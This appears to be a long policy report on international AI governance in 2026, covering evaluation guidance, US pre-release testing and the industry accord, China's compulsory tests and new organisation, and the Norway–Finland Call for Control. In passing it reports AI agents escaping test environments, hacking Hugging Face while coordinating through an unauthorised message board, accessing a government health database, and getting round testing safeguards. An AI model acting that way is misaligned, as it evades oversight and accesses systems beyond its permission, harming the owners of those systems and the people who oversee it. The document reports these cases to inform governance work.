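In February 2026 the network set out what its members agreed on and which questions remained open, just before the New Delhi summit. Members met again in Seoul that summer, alongside a major machine-learning conference, and completed their first joint guidance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes three further papers by individual institutes:

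- Singapore's institute explained how to test a whole AI system, such as a customer service tool, in conditions close to those in which people use it.
- Canada's argued that evaluators should publish their aims and methods but withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or bypass a safeguard.
- France's advised testers with little money to ask first which decision their results could change, then begin with quick tests and go deeper only if those give a reason to.

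These are sensible contributions from institutes that cannot match AISI's resources. The network's next subject is agents.

### Whether the members share a method

*Best Practice* (2026), the joint guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes how to run automated evaluations, in which software grades a model's answers. It is written for independent evaluators who use existing tests, and it covers the steps in order.

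An evaluator first decides why the test is needed and defines exactly what it should measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. The evaluator then chooses a suitable set of questions. A set is of little use if all the best models already score near the top, or if a model may have seen the answers during training.

The evaluator then designs the procedure and tries to bring out the model's full ability, because a badly worded prompt can make a capable model look weak. If software does the grading, people should check a sample of its decisions, also a lesson of the language exercise. Finally, the evaluator runs the test, keeps a record and looks for faults.

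The guidance's most useful advice is that graders should always score different models' answers by the same criteria, but that prompts need not always be identical. Identical prompts are fair for seeing how models respond to one particular prompt, but testers may have to adapt the prompt to each model to find the most it can do.

The agreement is real, but it covers the easiest part of the subject. The network left out human uplift studies and tests of agents, safeguards and how a model tends to behave. A government most needs these to find out whether a model would help someone make a weapon or escape human control. The network also left out how to interpret results. Two members could follow all the guidance, choose different questions and reach different conclusions about the same model.

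So far the network has produced shared advice and some shared experience, but not a method that all its members use. A shared method would require them to run a common set of tests under fixed conditions and accept one another's results. The joint exercises were a start, but they also showed how much work this would take. Even the vocabulary is unsettled. The network uses "capability elicitation" for what the American draft it relied on calls "performance optimisation".

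That draft, NIST AI 800-2, is the main source for the guidance. The network took its three principles for designing a test (comparability, similarity to real use and control of costs) from the draft and repeatedly refers readers to it. The guidance also recommends Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot as software with many tests installed. All three countries have therefore influenced the network by the second sign of influence, adoption of a text or tool, and the United States has done so with an institute that receives about $10 million a year.

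### Approval for new frontier models

In 2026 the administration began to take a much larger part in deciding who could use new models. When it cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable model, there was "a major panic among non-US thinkers on AI", Manthorpe writes in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*. Many of them urged their governments to act. Burnham's advisers, then preparing for government, wanted to reduce Britain's dependence on the United States but had not yet worked out how.

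On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. He had postponed a ceremony for a similar order less than two weeks before, as O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reported. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber security agency CISA 60 days to design a testing process. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works:

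1. Government specialists measure a model's hacking abilities with a classified set of tests.
2. The director of the NSA decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The threshold is classified too.
3. The government asks the developer for access to a covered model for up to 30 days before anyone else gets it.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, before a wider release.

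The order explicitly creates no power to license models or require approval for them, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, but the limits on government control are less clear in practice. Six weeks later, CNBC reported that the government was deciding who could join Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, programmes that give selected organisations early access to models with strong hacking abilities. The companies had previously chosen the participants themselves. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

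Some process of this kind makes sense because power companies and banks need time to repair their systems before such a model spreads. Somebody must choose who gets access first, and a government has better information about hostile states than a company does.

But the process is hard for outsiders to check. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money, review the assessments. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. No such criteria are public, so an allied government, or a hospital in an allied country, cannot know whether it could qualify.

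The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary AI testing framework, but it did not release the document or the measures it uses (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The same month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from British testers, but it dropped the request in October.

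Secrecy may be justified for the test questions, because publishing them would help attackers or let developers train for the test. But keeping the framework secret reduces American influence, because other governments cannot copy it as they copied NIST's published work on evaluation.

### A testing centre without a director

The centre that grew out of the US AI Safety Institute has lost two directors this year. The first lost the job within days of being hired in April. The second resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. The centre stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. OpenAI has asked for more funding for the centre.

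On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

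Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought the centre might gain influence and money by being closer to the president. Both are possible, but outsiders will struggle to tell which has happened if the centre does not publish its results.

### The White House Accord

Trump's 29 September agreement with AI companies relies on them to supervise themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a four-point plan that centres on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

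The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met Trump's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company has now agreed to do.

| Step | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up a safety monitoring team among its own staff | End of 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | End of 2026 |
| Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical controls | End of 2026 |
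| Adopt basic internal standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord | End of January 2027 |

The controls are partly a response to models breaking into systems they were not supposed to access, as several had done that summer. The White House said the companies should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report).

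All six companies had already accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul. Under these commitments, each company mostly judges its own conduct, so an outside auditor would be useful. Outside auditing is also close to the third of Burnham's principles, that independent experts should check how developers manage risk.

The deadlines are easy to meet, however. A company can hire an auditor by December 31 without giving the auditor anything important to examine, and Stan points out that no date is set for completing an audit. None of the deadlines covers a threshold for holding back a model, which was the most important part of the Seoul text. The pledges are voluntary, and as of November the government had not explained how it would monitor them.

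Leverage over American companies gives the accord one advantage over most foreign schemes. The task force could call the leading developers together and get dates from them within about two months, whereas Japan has had to wait for several companies to submit reports they had already promised.

### Opposition to global governance

The administration wants other countries to use American AI but does not want them to make rules for it together. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, recalled that Vice President Vance had tried in Paris to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). His delegation rejected global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty" (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports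 at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

In the American version of sovereignty, a country builds its own systems with American technology. That would give it more control than renting a finished service, but it could still lose access to the next model if the US government objected. The restrictions on Fable made this risk obvious only a few months after the speech.

The United States has had some success getting its preferred wording into international texts. MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology, observed that the New Delhi Declaration's emphasis on "industry-led voluntary measures" matched the administration's positions. The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), issued in North Carolina on 2 September under the American presidency, opened with productivity, competitiveness and industrial growth. Britain will have to persuade the same group to take up safety in 2027.

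Other governments are paying more attention to the risks. AI came up in 128 of 194 statements at the UN General Assembly in September, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). At the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI, Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His position left room for narrower cooperation, such as an arrangement with China on AI incidents.

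### Leverage from companies or a lost lead

The American case can be read as evidence that leverage comes from the companies and that early safety spending hardly matters, and the events of 2026 support much of this reading. The White House could decide who used new models at home and abroad, even though the testing centre had no permanent director and had gone quiet. Anthropic appears to have followed the White House's request to leave out AISI, which had spent far more on testing than the American centre and had done nothing to lose the company's trust.

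But the centre's $10 million is a poor measure of US expertise. The NSA has decades of experience in finding flaws in software, paid for from budgets unrelated to AI safety. The government could run a classified test of hacking ability because it already employed people who understood hacking. The case therefore shows that a country that already has the expertise can do without a large safety institute, at least for cyber risks.

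The leverage is also more useful for blocking action than for winning cooperation. Washington can delay a model, or weaken a declaration by refusing to sign it. It is less able to make foreign testers trust American results, and control over access does not help much in writing rules that other governments want to adopt.

According to the other reading, the United States gave up an early lead in setting norms and others took it over. It chaired the first meeting of the institutes, but Britain now coordinates the network and Singapore led much of the joint testing. In 2024 the American institute published test results with AISI, but its successor has stopped publishing. Biden's reporting requirement lapsed, and California and South Korea now use its threshold in their laws.

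Other countries have mostly taken over organising meetings and the slow work of improving tests, and even in this work they started from NIST's draft. They do not set the rules for frontier models. No middle power has taken over decisions about training or release, because those decisions were never open to other countries. The network's new name and narrower subject suit the current American government better than the original ones did.

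On balance, the first reading better explains what happened to the models in 2026, and the second better explains what happened to the science of testing them. The American position in that science could weaken further. NIST had a draft ready when the network wanted guidance on automated tests, but Singapore and Britain have done much of the joint work on agents so far. If CAISI continues to publish nothing, the network will probably use their work as the starting point for its guidance on agents.

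The larger risk for Washington is that it could lose foreign customers. The export programme depends on foreign governments and companies choosing American AI for systems they expect to run for years. Each time the White House withholds a model from an ally, it gives that ally a reason to pay for an alternative, even an inferior one. American models may be good enough that most countries keep buying them anyway, but the administration is losing trust that its own Action Plan relies on.

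## China: linking development and security, and proposing new international bodies

China is the other critical state for any rule on frontier models, and its officials start from a different idea of safety. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. In official texts it can mean that a model does not malfunction, that hackers cannot enter a network or that a chatbot does not criticise the Communist Party, and it often means all three. Chinese officials have therefore never had to choose between the two terms, as British ministers did when they changed an institute's name from "safety" to "security".

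Official texts usually pair *anquan* with development. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and called for AI that was "safe, reliable and controllable". It set numerical targets for industry, including core AI industries worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030. Those industries were worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about US$175 billion) in 2025, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua. If the definition has stayed the same, China met that target five years early. The plan's safety goals for 2025 were only a first set of laws and ethical norms and some ability to assess and control risks, so progress on them can't be calculated in the same way.

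The five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 devoted one of its parts to coordinating development and security. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping repeated the three adjectives from 2017 to the Politburo, the party's leadership, and called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. In its proposals for the current plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, the party promotes the use of AI across the economy and calls for better laws and ethical rules. Separately, it lists AI with nuclear technology, biology and space among the fields in which the state should strengthen national security.

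Pairing development with security lets officials tighten a rule in the name of security or loosen it in the name of growth. In April 2023, for example, the internet regulator proposed requiring companies to guarantee the accuracy of their training data. The final rules, issued three months later, required only that companies take effective measures to improve accuracy, and exempted models not offered to the public.

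### Compulsory tests before release

China's regulator, unlike Britain's institute, can keep a service off the market until it passes a test. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, which in practice covers most chatbots. A company tests its own model and sends the results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials then put their own questions to the model before the national office adds the service to a public list. The list had 346 entries by the end of March 2025.

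A technical document from 2024 set out what companies should test, and a revised version became a national standard in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks. Eight concern "core socialist values", including incitement to subversion, and nine concern discrimination. Most of the others are commercial wrongdoing or violations of people's rights. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should not answer. It must also refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set of legitimate questions, so a company cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

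None of the 31 risks deals specifically with help in making a biological weapon or with a model that evades human control, although the document did advise companies to watch for such dangers. A company could therefore pass a strict test without anyone measuring the abilities that most worried ministers at Bletchley, where China signed the declaration. AISI, by contrast, measures those abilities but cannot stop a release.

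The AI Safety Governance Framework comes closer to the subjects AISI works on. A national standards committee on cyber security published it in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The first version separated risks in the technology itself from risks in its use, and raised the possibility that AI could one day try to take control from people. The revision also covered wider effects on society, such as job losses, and added a way to grade risks. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) also credits China with new guidelines for trustworthy AI that address loss of control. The framework has no penalties, so its effect on developers depends on how much of it officials turn into standards and rules.

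Since September 2025, China has required companies to mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video with a visible label and with data hidden in the file.

### A network in place of an institute

The China AI Safety and Development Association represents the country in meetings with foreign safety institutes. It first appeared internationally in February 2025, at an event alongside the Paris summit. Its Chinese name reverses the English order, putting development before safety.

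The association is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. Its structure is closer to that of the Canadian and Indian institutes than to that of AISI. Its budget and staff numbers do not appear to be public, and it is unclear whether any developer gives it models before release. It has no legal authority over companies.

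Some of its members do test for severe risks. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework with warning levels for dangers such as cyber attacks, biological weapons and self-replication. The laboratory tested several recent models and found that none had crossed its red lines. This is evidence that Chinese scientists take these risks seriously, but the laboratory also trains its own models, so it is not an independent tester in the way AISI is.

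A foreign institute that wants to compare methods with China can talk to these scientists, but they cannot make commitments on behalf of the regulator, which decides which services reach the Chinese public.

### From an initiative to an organisation

China has made four main diplomatic offers since 2023.

| Date | Offer | Main content | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Equal rights to develop AI, respect for sovereignty, human control and a leading role for the UN | Statement announced by Xi |
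| July 2024 | UN resolution on capacity building | Help for developing countries with skills, technology and infrastructure | Non-binding resolution, adopted without a vote |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Thirteen proposals, on subjects from shared infrastructure and open-source models to safety and standards | Chinese government plan |
| July 2026 | World AI Cooperation Organization | A permanent body for cooperation and governance | Treaty |

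The timing suggests that China wanted to offer an alternative to Western plans. Xi announced the Initiative two weeks before the Bletchley summit, and China released its Action Plan three days after the American one. Premier Li Qiang proposed the new organisation when he presented the plan in Shanghai.

A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, signed its founding agreement. The organisation will be headquartered in Shanghai. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), its purpose is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". This goal is too general for developers to use in deciding how to test a model or when to hold one back.

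China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, making China the first of 38 founding members to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Several more countries therefore seem to have joined after July. The organisation was not yet fully operational.

### Which governments have adopted Chinese texts

The UN resolution is the clearest case of other governments adopting a Chinese text. More than 140 countries, including the United States, co-sponsored it. China had supported an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI a few months earlier, so each power was willing to back the other's text while both were mild. The Chinese resolution encourages governments to help one another but doesn't require them to.

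Joining the new organisation is a stronger sign of support than signing a summit declaration, because a treaty usually needs national approval. But 37 of the 38 members had yet to approve it in early November, and even all 38 would fall well short of Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point. Indonesia also signed the Bletchley Declaration, so joining the Chinese body does not mean rejecting the other forums. A government may simply want training and cheap computing from whoever offers them.

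The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), which includes the United States, is a more doubtful case. China chaired it in 2026. In November, China's senior official, Chen Xu, said that members had reached a consensus on using AI safely (Stan, 2026, *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China’s Chen Xu says*). This was the host's own account, and two days later Trump spoke against global AI rules at the leaders' meeting.

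Influence also runs in the other direction, from the summits to Chinese experts. The World Internet Conference report of November 2026, written mainly by Chinese researchers, recommends that developers set thresholds in advance, keep the means to shut a system down, and test for dangerous capabilities before deployment when the harm could be widespread and irreversible. These steps are close to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul. The ideas may have come through contributors such as Malcolm Murray of the French organisation SaferAI, who helped score companies' safety frameworks in 2025. The report is not a statement of Chinese government policy.

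### What open models and training programmes carry abroad

Chinese companies may have more effect abroad than Chinese diplomats. DeepSeek, Alibaba and others release many of their models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. These are among the most widely used open-weight models.

A model trained to pass the Chinese test keeps some of the resulting behaviour when it is used abroad, which is a small version of Bradford's de facto effect. The American testing centre's 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models did. The centre is hardly neutral, but anyone with a copy of the models can check the finding.

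The effect is fairly easy to undo, however. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model retrained to answer questions the original avoided. The system of assessment and registration does not cover use of the model elsewhere, because the 2023 rules apply only to services for the public in China.

Open weights also make it harder to establish a norm of holding back dangerous models. A developer cannot recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. Any agreement to hold back such models would therefore burden Chinese companies more than American ones that keep their weights private. The World Internet Conference report proposes coordinated arrangements for finding risks in open models quickly and tracing responsibility, but the downloaded copies would remain in circulation.

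Training programmes are a slower way to gain influence. In September 2024 China promised ten AI training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025. An official who learns to test AI with Chinese tools may well keep using them at home. It is hard to find clear cases of a ministry adopting a Chinese standard after its staff attended, which would be evidence of influence.

### Censorship, state interest and the Chinese reply

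Some observers see the new organisation mainly as a tool of Chinese power. PYMNTS's *29 Nations Join China-Led World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) called it a significant step by Beijing to "institutionalize its influence" over the rules for new technology. Britain and the United States also promoted institutions that suited them, so self-interest alone does not set China apart.

Censorship is a more serious objection. Under Chinese rules, a chatbot that gives an honest account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings fails a safety test. A government that adopted those rules could also use them to silence its own critics, and some governments might want to. The new organisation would be unlikely to object, because the Chinese texts emphasise sovereignty. Much of the technical work does not have this problem, because a test for help with nerve agents measures the same thing in China as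 it does in Britain.

The Chinese government argues that Western forums exclude most of the world. The 2023 Initiative opposed "exclusive groups", and Li warned in 2025 that AI could become a game for a few countries and companies. Figures from a UN advisory body support the complaint. It found in 2024 that seven countries belonged to all of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, while 118 countries belonged to none. China has never been a member of the network of AI safety institutes, and its developers cannot take part in the Hiroshima reporting scheme. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made a similar case at the Shanghai conference, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table", Xinhua reported.

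The reply is weaker against the summits, because India's declaration had the support of 89 countries, more than twice as many as have joined the Chinese organisation. Membership also does not guarantee much influence. That will depend on the voting rules and on who pays, and China is the host and by far the largest AI power among the members that Xinhua named.

### The incident channel with the United States

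In the autumn of 2026, a narrow arrangement between China and the United States grew out of trade talks. On 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, and the two sides discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). China's commerce ministry counted that round of talks as the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

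Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. Their governments then published separate statements, on 25 and 26 September. Both governments promised a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the American statement as using "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

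An incident that July shows why such a channel could be useful. According to the Center on International Cooperation, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of the company's test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If similar agents broke into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government. A quick message could prevent retaliation if its recipients believed it.

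Bessent said in November that the United States wanted the two governments to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and to keep people in charge of important decisions. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

China's public summary did not list those subjects. As of 17 November, neither government had said who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical fault for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive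 technical information.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for joint work on AI's security risks and for human control of AI, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A bilateral channel suits both positions because it gives China recognition as an equal without requiring the United States to accept international rules.

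Bessent said the next day that the leaders had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, but the scope of the agreement is unclear from his account. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he refers at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to major military operations. The narrower version would still allow an AI system to act alone in smaller operations. Either version would extend the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

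Mistrust limits how much the two governments can cooperate. In the same interview, Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. That week, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. An incident channel can work between rivals, since each benefits from a warning. Exchanging test results would be harder, because each government would have to trust the other's reports on its own companies' models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could at least agree on who staffs the channel and what counts as an incident.

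## Norway and Finland: an appeal at the United Nations without a large safety programme

Norway and Finland have no frontier developer, no large market and no well-known testing institute, and neither signed the Bletchley Declaration in its own right. On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. If other governments support proposals only from countries that have invested for years, the Call should have struggled to find supporters.

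### What the two countries had built

Norway has spent money on AI, but mostly for purposes other than safety. The government's *Tale på NORA årskonferanse for 2026* (2026), a speech to AI researchers, mentions 1.3 billion kroner for national research centres. That is roughly £100 million, about what Britain first gave its taskforce. The main aims of the Norwegian funding, however, are competitiveness and the practical use of research. The government is also paying for Norwegian language models so that the country keeps control of its data.

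Norwegian officials know more about AI products than about frontier models. The data protection authority runs a "sandbox" in which companies test real systems under supervision, and it publishes the lessons, according to the Norwegian government's *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process*. The government's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* states that Norway, though outside the EU, plans to apply the AI Act's risk categories. Ministers proposed international rules before they had finished a national strategy for AI safety, which they were still working on three weeks after the launch of the Call (Urke 2026, *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll*).

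Finland had one of the first national AI strategies, in 2017, but a figure for its spending on AI safety is hard to find. The foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, decided to appoint an expert group on how AI affects the balance of power and the security of states, which she said had received less attention than its effects on jobs and the economy. The group makes recommendations and does not test models, according to the Finnish foreign ministry's *Foreign Minister Valtonen to appoint expert group*.

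Neither country was a founding member of the network of safety institutes, though Finland belongs to the EU, which was one of the ten founders. Some research at their universities is surely relevant to safety, but neither government seems to have had a team that could test a frontier model before its release.

Warnings from people inside the AI companies prompted Støre to act. In early September Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, warned publicly about how fast AI was being developed. Støre told a news agency that if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, the state would have stepped in. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported on 16 September that he was in close contact with foreign colleagues about AI. The Call appeared five days later.

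### What the signatories ask for

The text takes up about a page in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It begins with recent cases in which AI systems got round testing safeguards and entered real systems without permission. Its central principle is that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Three requests follow, each to a different audience.

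The signatories ask companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. The request for mandatory testing is odd because only a government can oblige a company to test, and the signatories do not promise to pass such laws. The EU already has a binding evaluation duty, so the Commission and the eight EU countries that signed were mostly asking others to adopt similar requirements.

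They also do not specify how much access is enough. An evaluator who can only send prompts to a model learns less than one who can also see how the company trained it. The Call provides no way to overcome the obstacle AISI met that month, when the developers' home government objected to early access.

Governments and regional organisations are to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation. Sharing reports makes sense because people in many countries use the same models. If an AI agent broke into a hospital network in Kenya, a Norwegian hospital using the same agent would want to know that day. But governments would first have to agree on what counts as serious, because otherwise some might report every minor fault and others almost nothing.

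The third request is for UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution. It would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. For example, states might agree on a threshold for a model's ability to attack a power grid unaided. If evaluators found that a new model had crossed it, the institution would call a meeting.

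The signatories name no thresholds and do not propose giving the institution the power to stop a model. The institution would also depend on evaluators with good access, so the third request is unlikely to work unless companies and governments accept the first. The word "explore" is weak enough that a government could sign without wanting the institution.

### Who signed and who did not

The 22 names on the Finnish list are Ursula von der Leyen, for the European Commission, and leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, including two leaders from Finland. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the total at 21 countries and the Commission. Another country may have joined, since the text remains open to endorsement, or the higher figure may count Finland twice.

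Eleven of the 20 countries are European: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The group is fairly varied. Kazakhstan had joined China's new AI organisation two months earlier, while Canada and Singapore had both worked on AI governance for years.

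But the 20 countries that signed are less than a third of the number Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to need before it reaches a tipping point, and neither critical state is among them.

Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and France are also missing from the list, so none of the four countries that had hosted an AI summit supported the Call at its launch. None of the five appears to have given a public reason, but their speeches that week, several of which Jahangir and Hendrix collected, hint at possible reasons. Burnham and Takaichi each promoted a project of their own, the future Manchester Compact and the Hiroshima Process. South Korea's president proposed a global AI hub to spread the technology's benefits. India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to shape its own AI ecosystem, which is hard to reconcile with compulsory tests by outsiders.

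France's absence is the hardest to explain by policy differences, because two days after the launch its foreign minister urged states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. Governments with their own initiatives may be reluctant to promote another country's. If so, early investment can make a country less willing to join a coalition it does not lead. But Canada and Singapore signed despite having their own initiatives, so this can only be part of the explanation. Some governments may also have wanted to avoid annoying Washington.

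### The debates that week

A later UN count found that 135 leaders raised AI that week, compared with the earlier figure of 128 statements, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The leaders disagreed about what to do. Türkiye's president, whose foreign minister had signed the Call, wanted a UN convention on AI, while Argentina's president promised not to regulate in advance. Nigeria's vice-president said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that every state should have the chance to shape the rules.

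The Security Council had already debated AI a year before its meeting on frontier risk on 23 September 2026. In the earlier debate, held under South Korea's presidency, members worried mainly about military misuse, digital inequality and the need for global rules, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. France, which chaired the 2026 meeting, argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. The Center on International Cooperation explains that this reasoning would bring frontier models within the Council's responsibility for international security. On the day of the 2026 meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

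Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the Council. Several of their proposals, which Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises, were close to those in the Call:

- Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. He also called for licences for frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.
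- Sam Altman of OpenAI supported common standards for measuring capabilities, as well as fast incident reporting.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested beginning with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to evaluate frontier models and verify what others tell them.

Support from the companies makes such rules more likely, but it also makes the Call's effect harder to detect. If OpenAI starts reporting incidents to governments next year, the Call may not be the reason, because OpenAI's chief executive had already asked for such reporting.

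The great powers were further apart. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said the rapid development of frontier AI was no reason to pause, according to Xinhua. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for international cooperation that gives development and security equal weight. Russia's representative wanted people to stay in control of AI, but said each state should set its own controls. Rivals can therefore share the principle of human control while disagreeing about an international body to enforce it.

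Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, raised a different objection. He took calls to slow frontier development seriously, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". In a slowdown, a country that builds no frontier models could wait longer for useful tools and have no say in who gets them first. The secrecy of the American process for new models gives some grounds for this worry.

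The signatories tried to address this concern by writing that stronger oversight must not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, and by asking for evaluation capacity in all regions. They attached no money to either aim, and countries that cannot test models themselves have to rely on other countries' evaluations.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

The "existing international mechanisms" in the Call probably include two new UN bodies. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, according to *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg. Bengio co-chairs the panel and also chairs the scientific review that Britain funds. As the Assembly opened, the panel published an account of the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated through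 an unauthorised message board.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments. It grew out of agreements made at the UN in 2024 and began with a high-level meeting in September 2025, according to the Stimson Center. Its first full session was in Geneva, and the second will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

The two bodies could do part of what the Call proposes. The panel could explain what models can do, and the dialogue could bring states together. Neither can make a company hand over a model or report an incident, so they would need new powers to carry out verification.

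### How much the Call borrowed

Almost every element of the text had appeared somewhere before.

| Part of the Call | Earlier version | What the signatories changed |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | China's Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Applied the principle to frontier models in particular |
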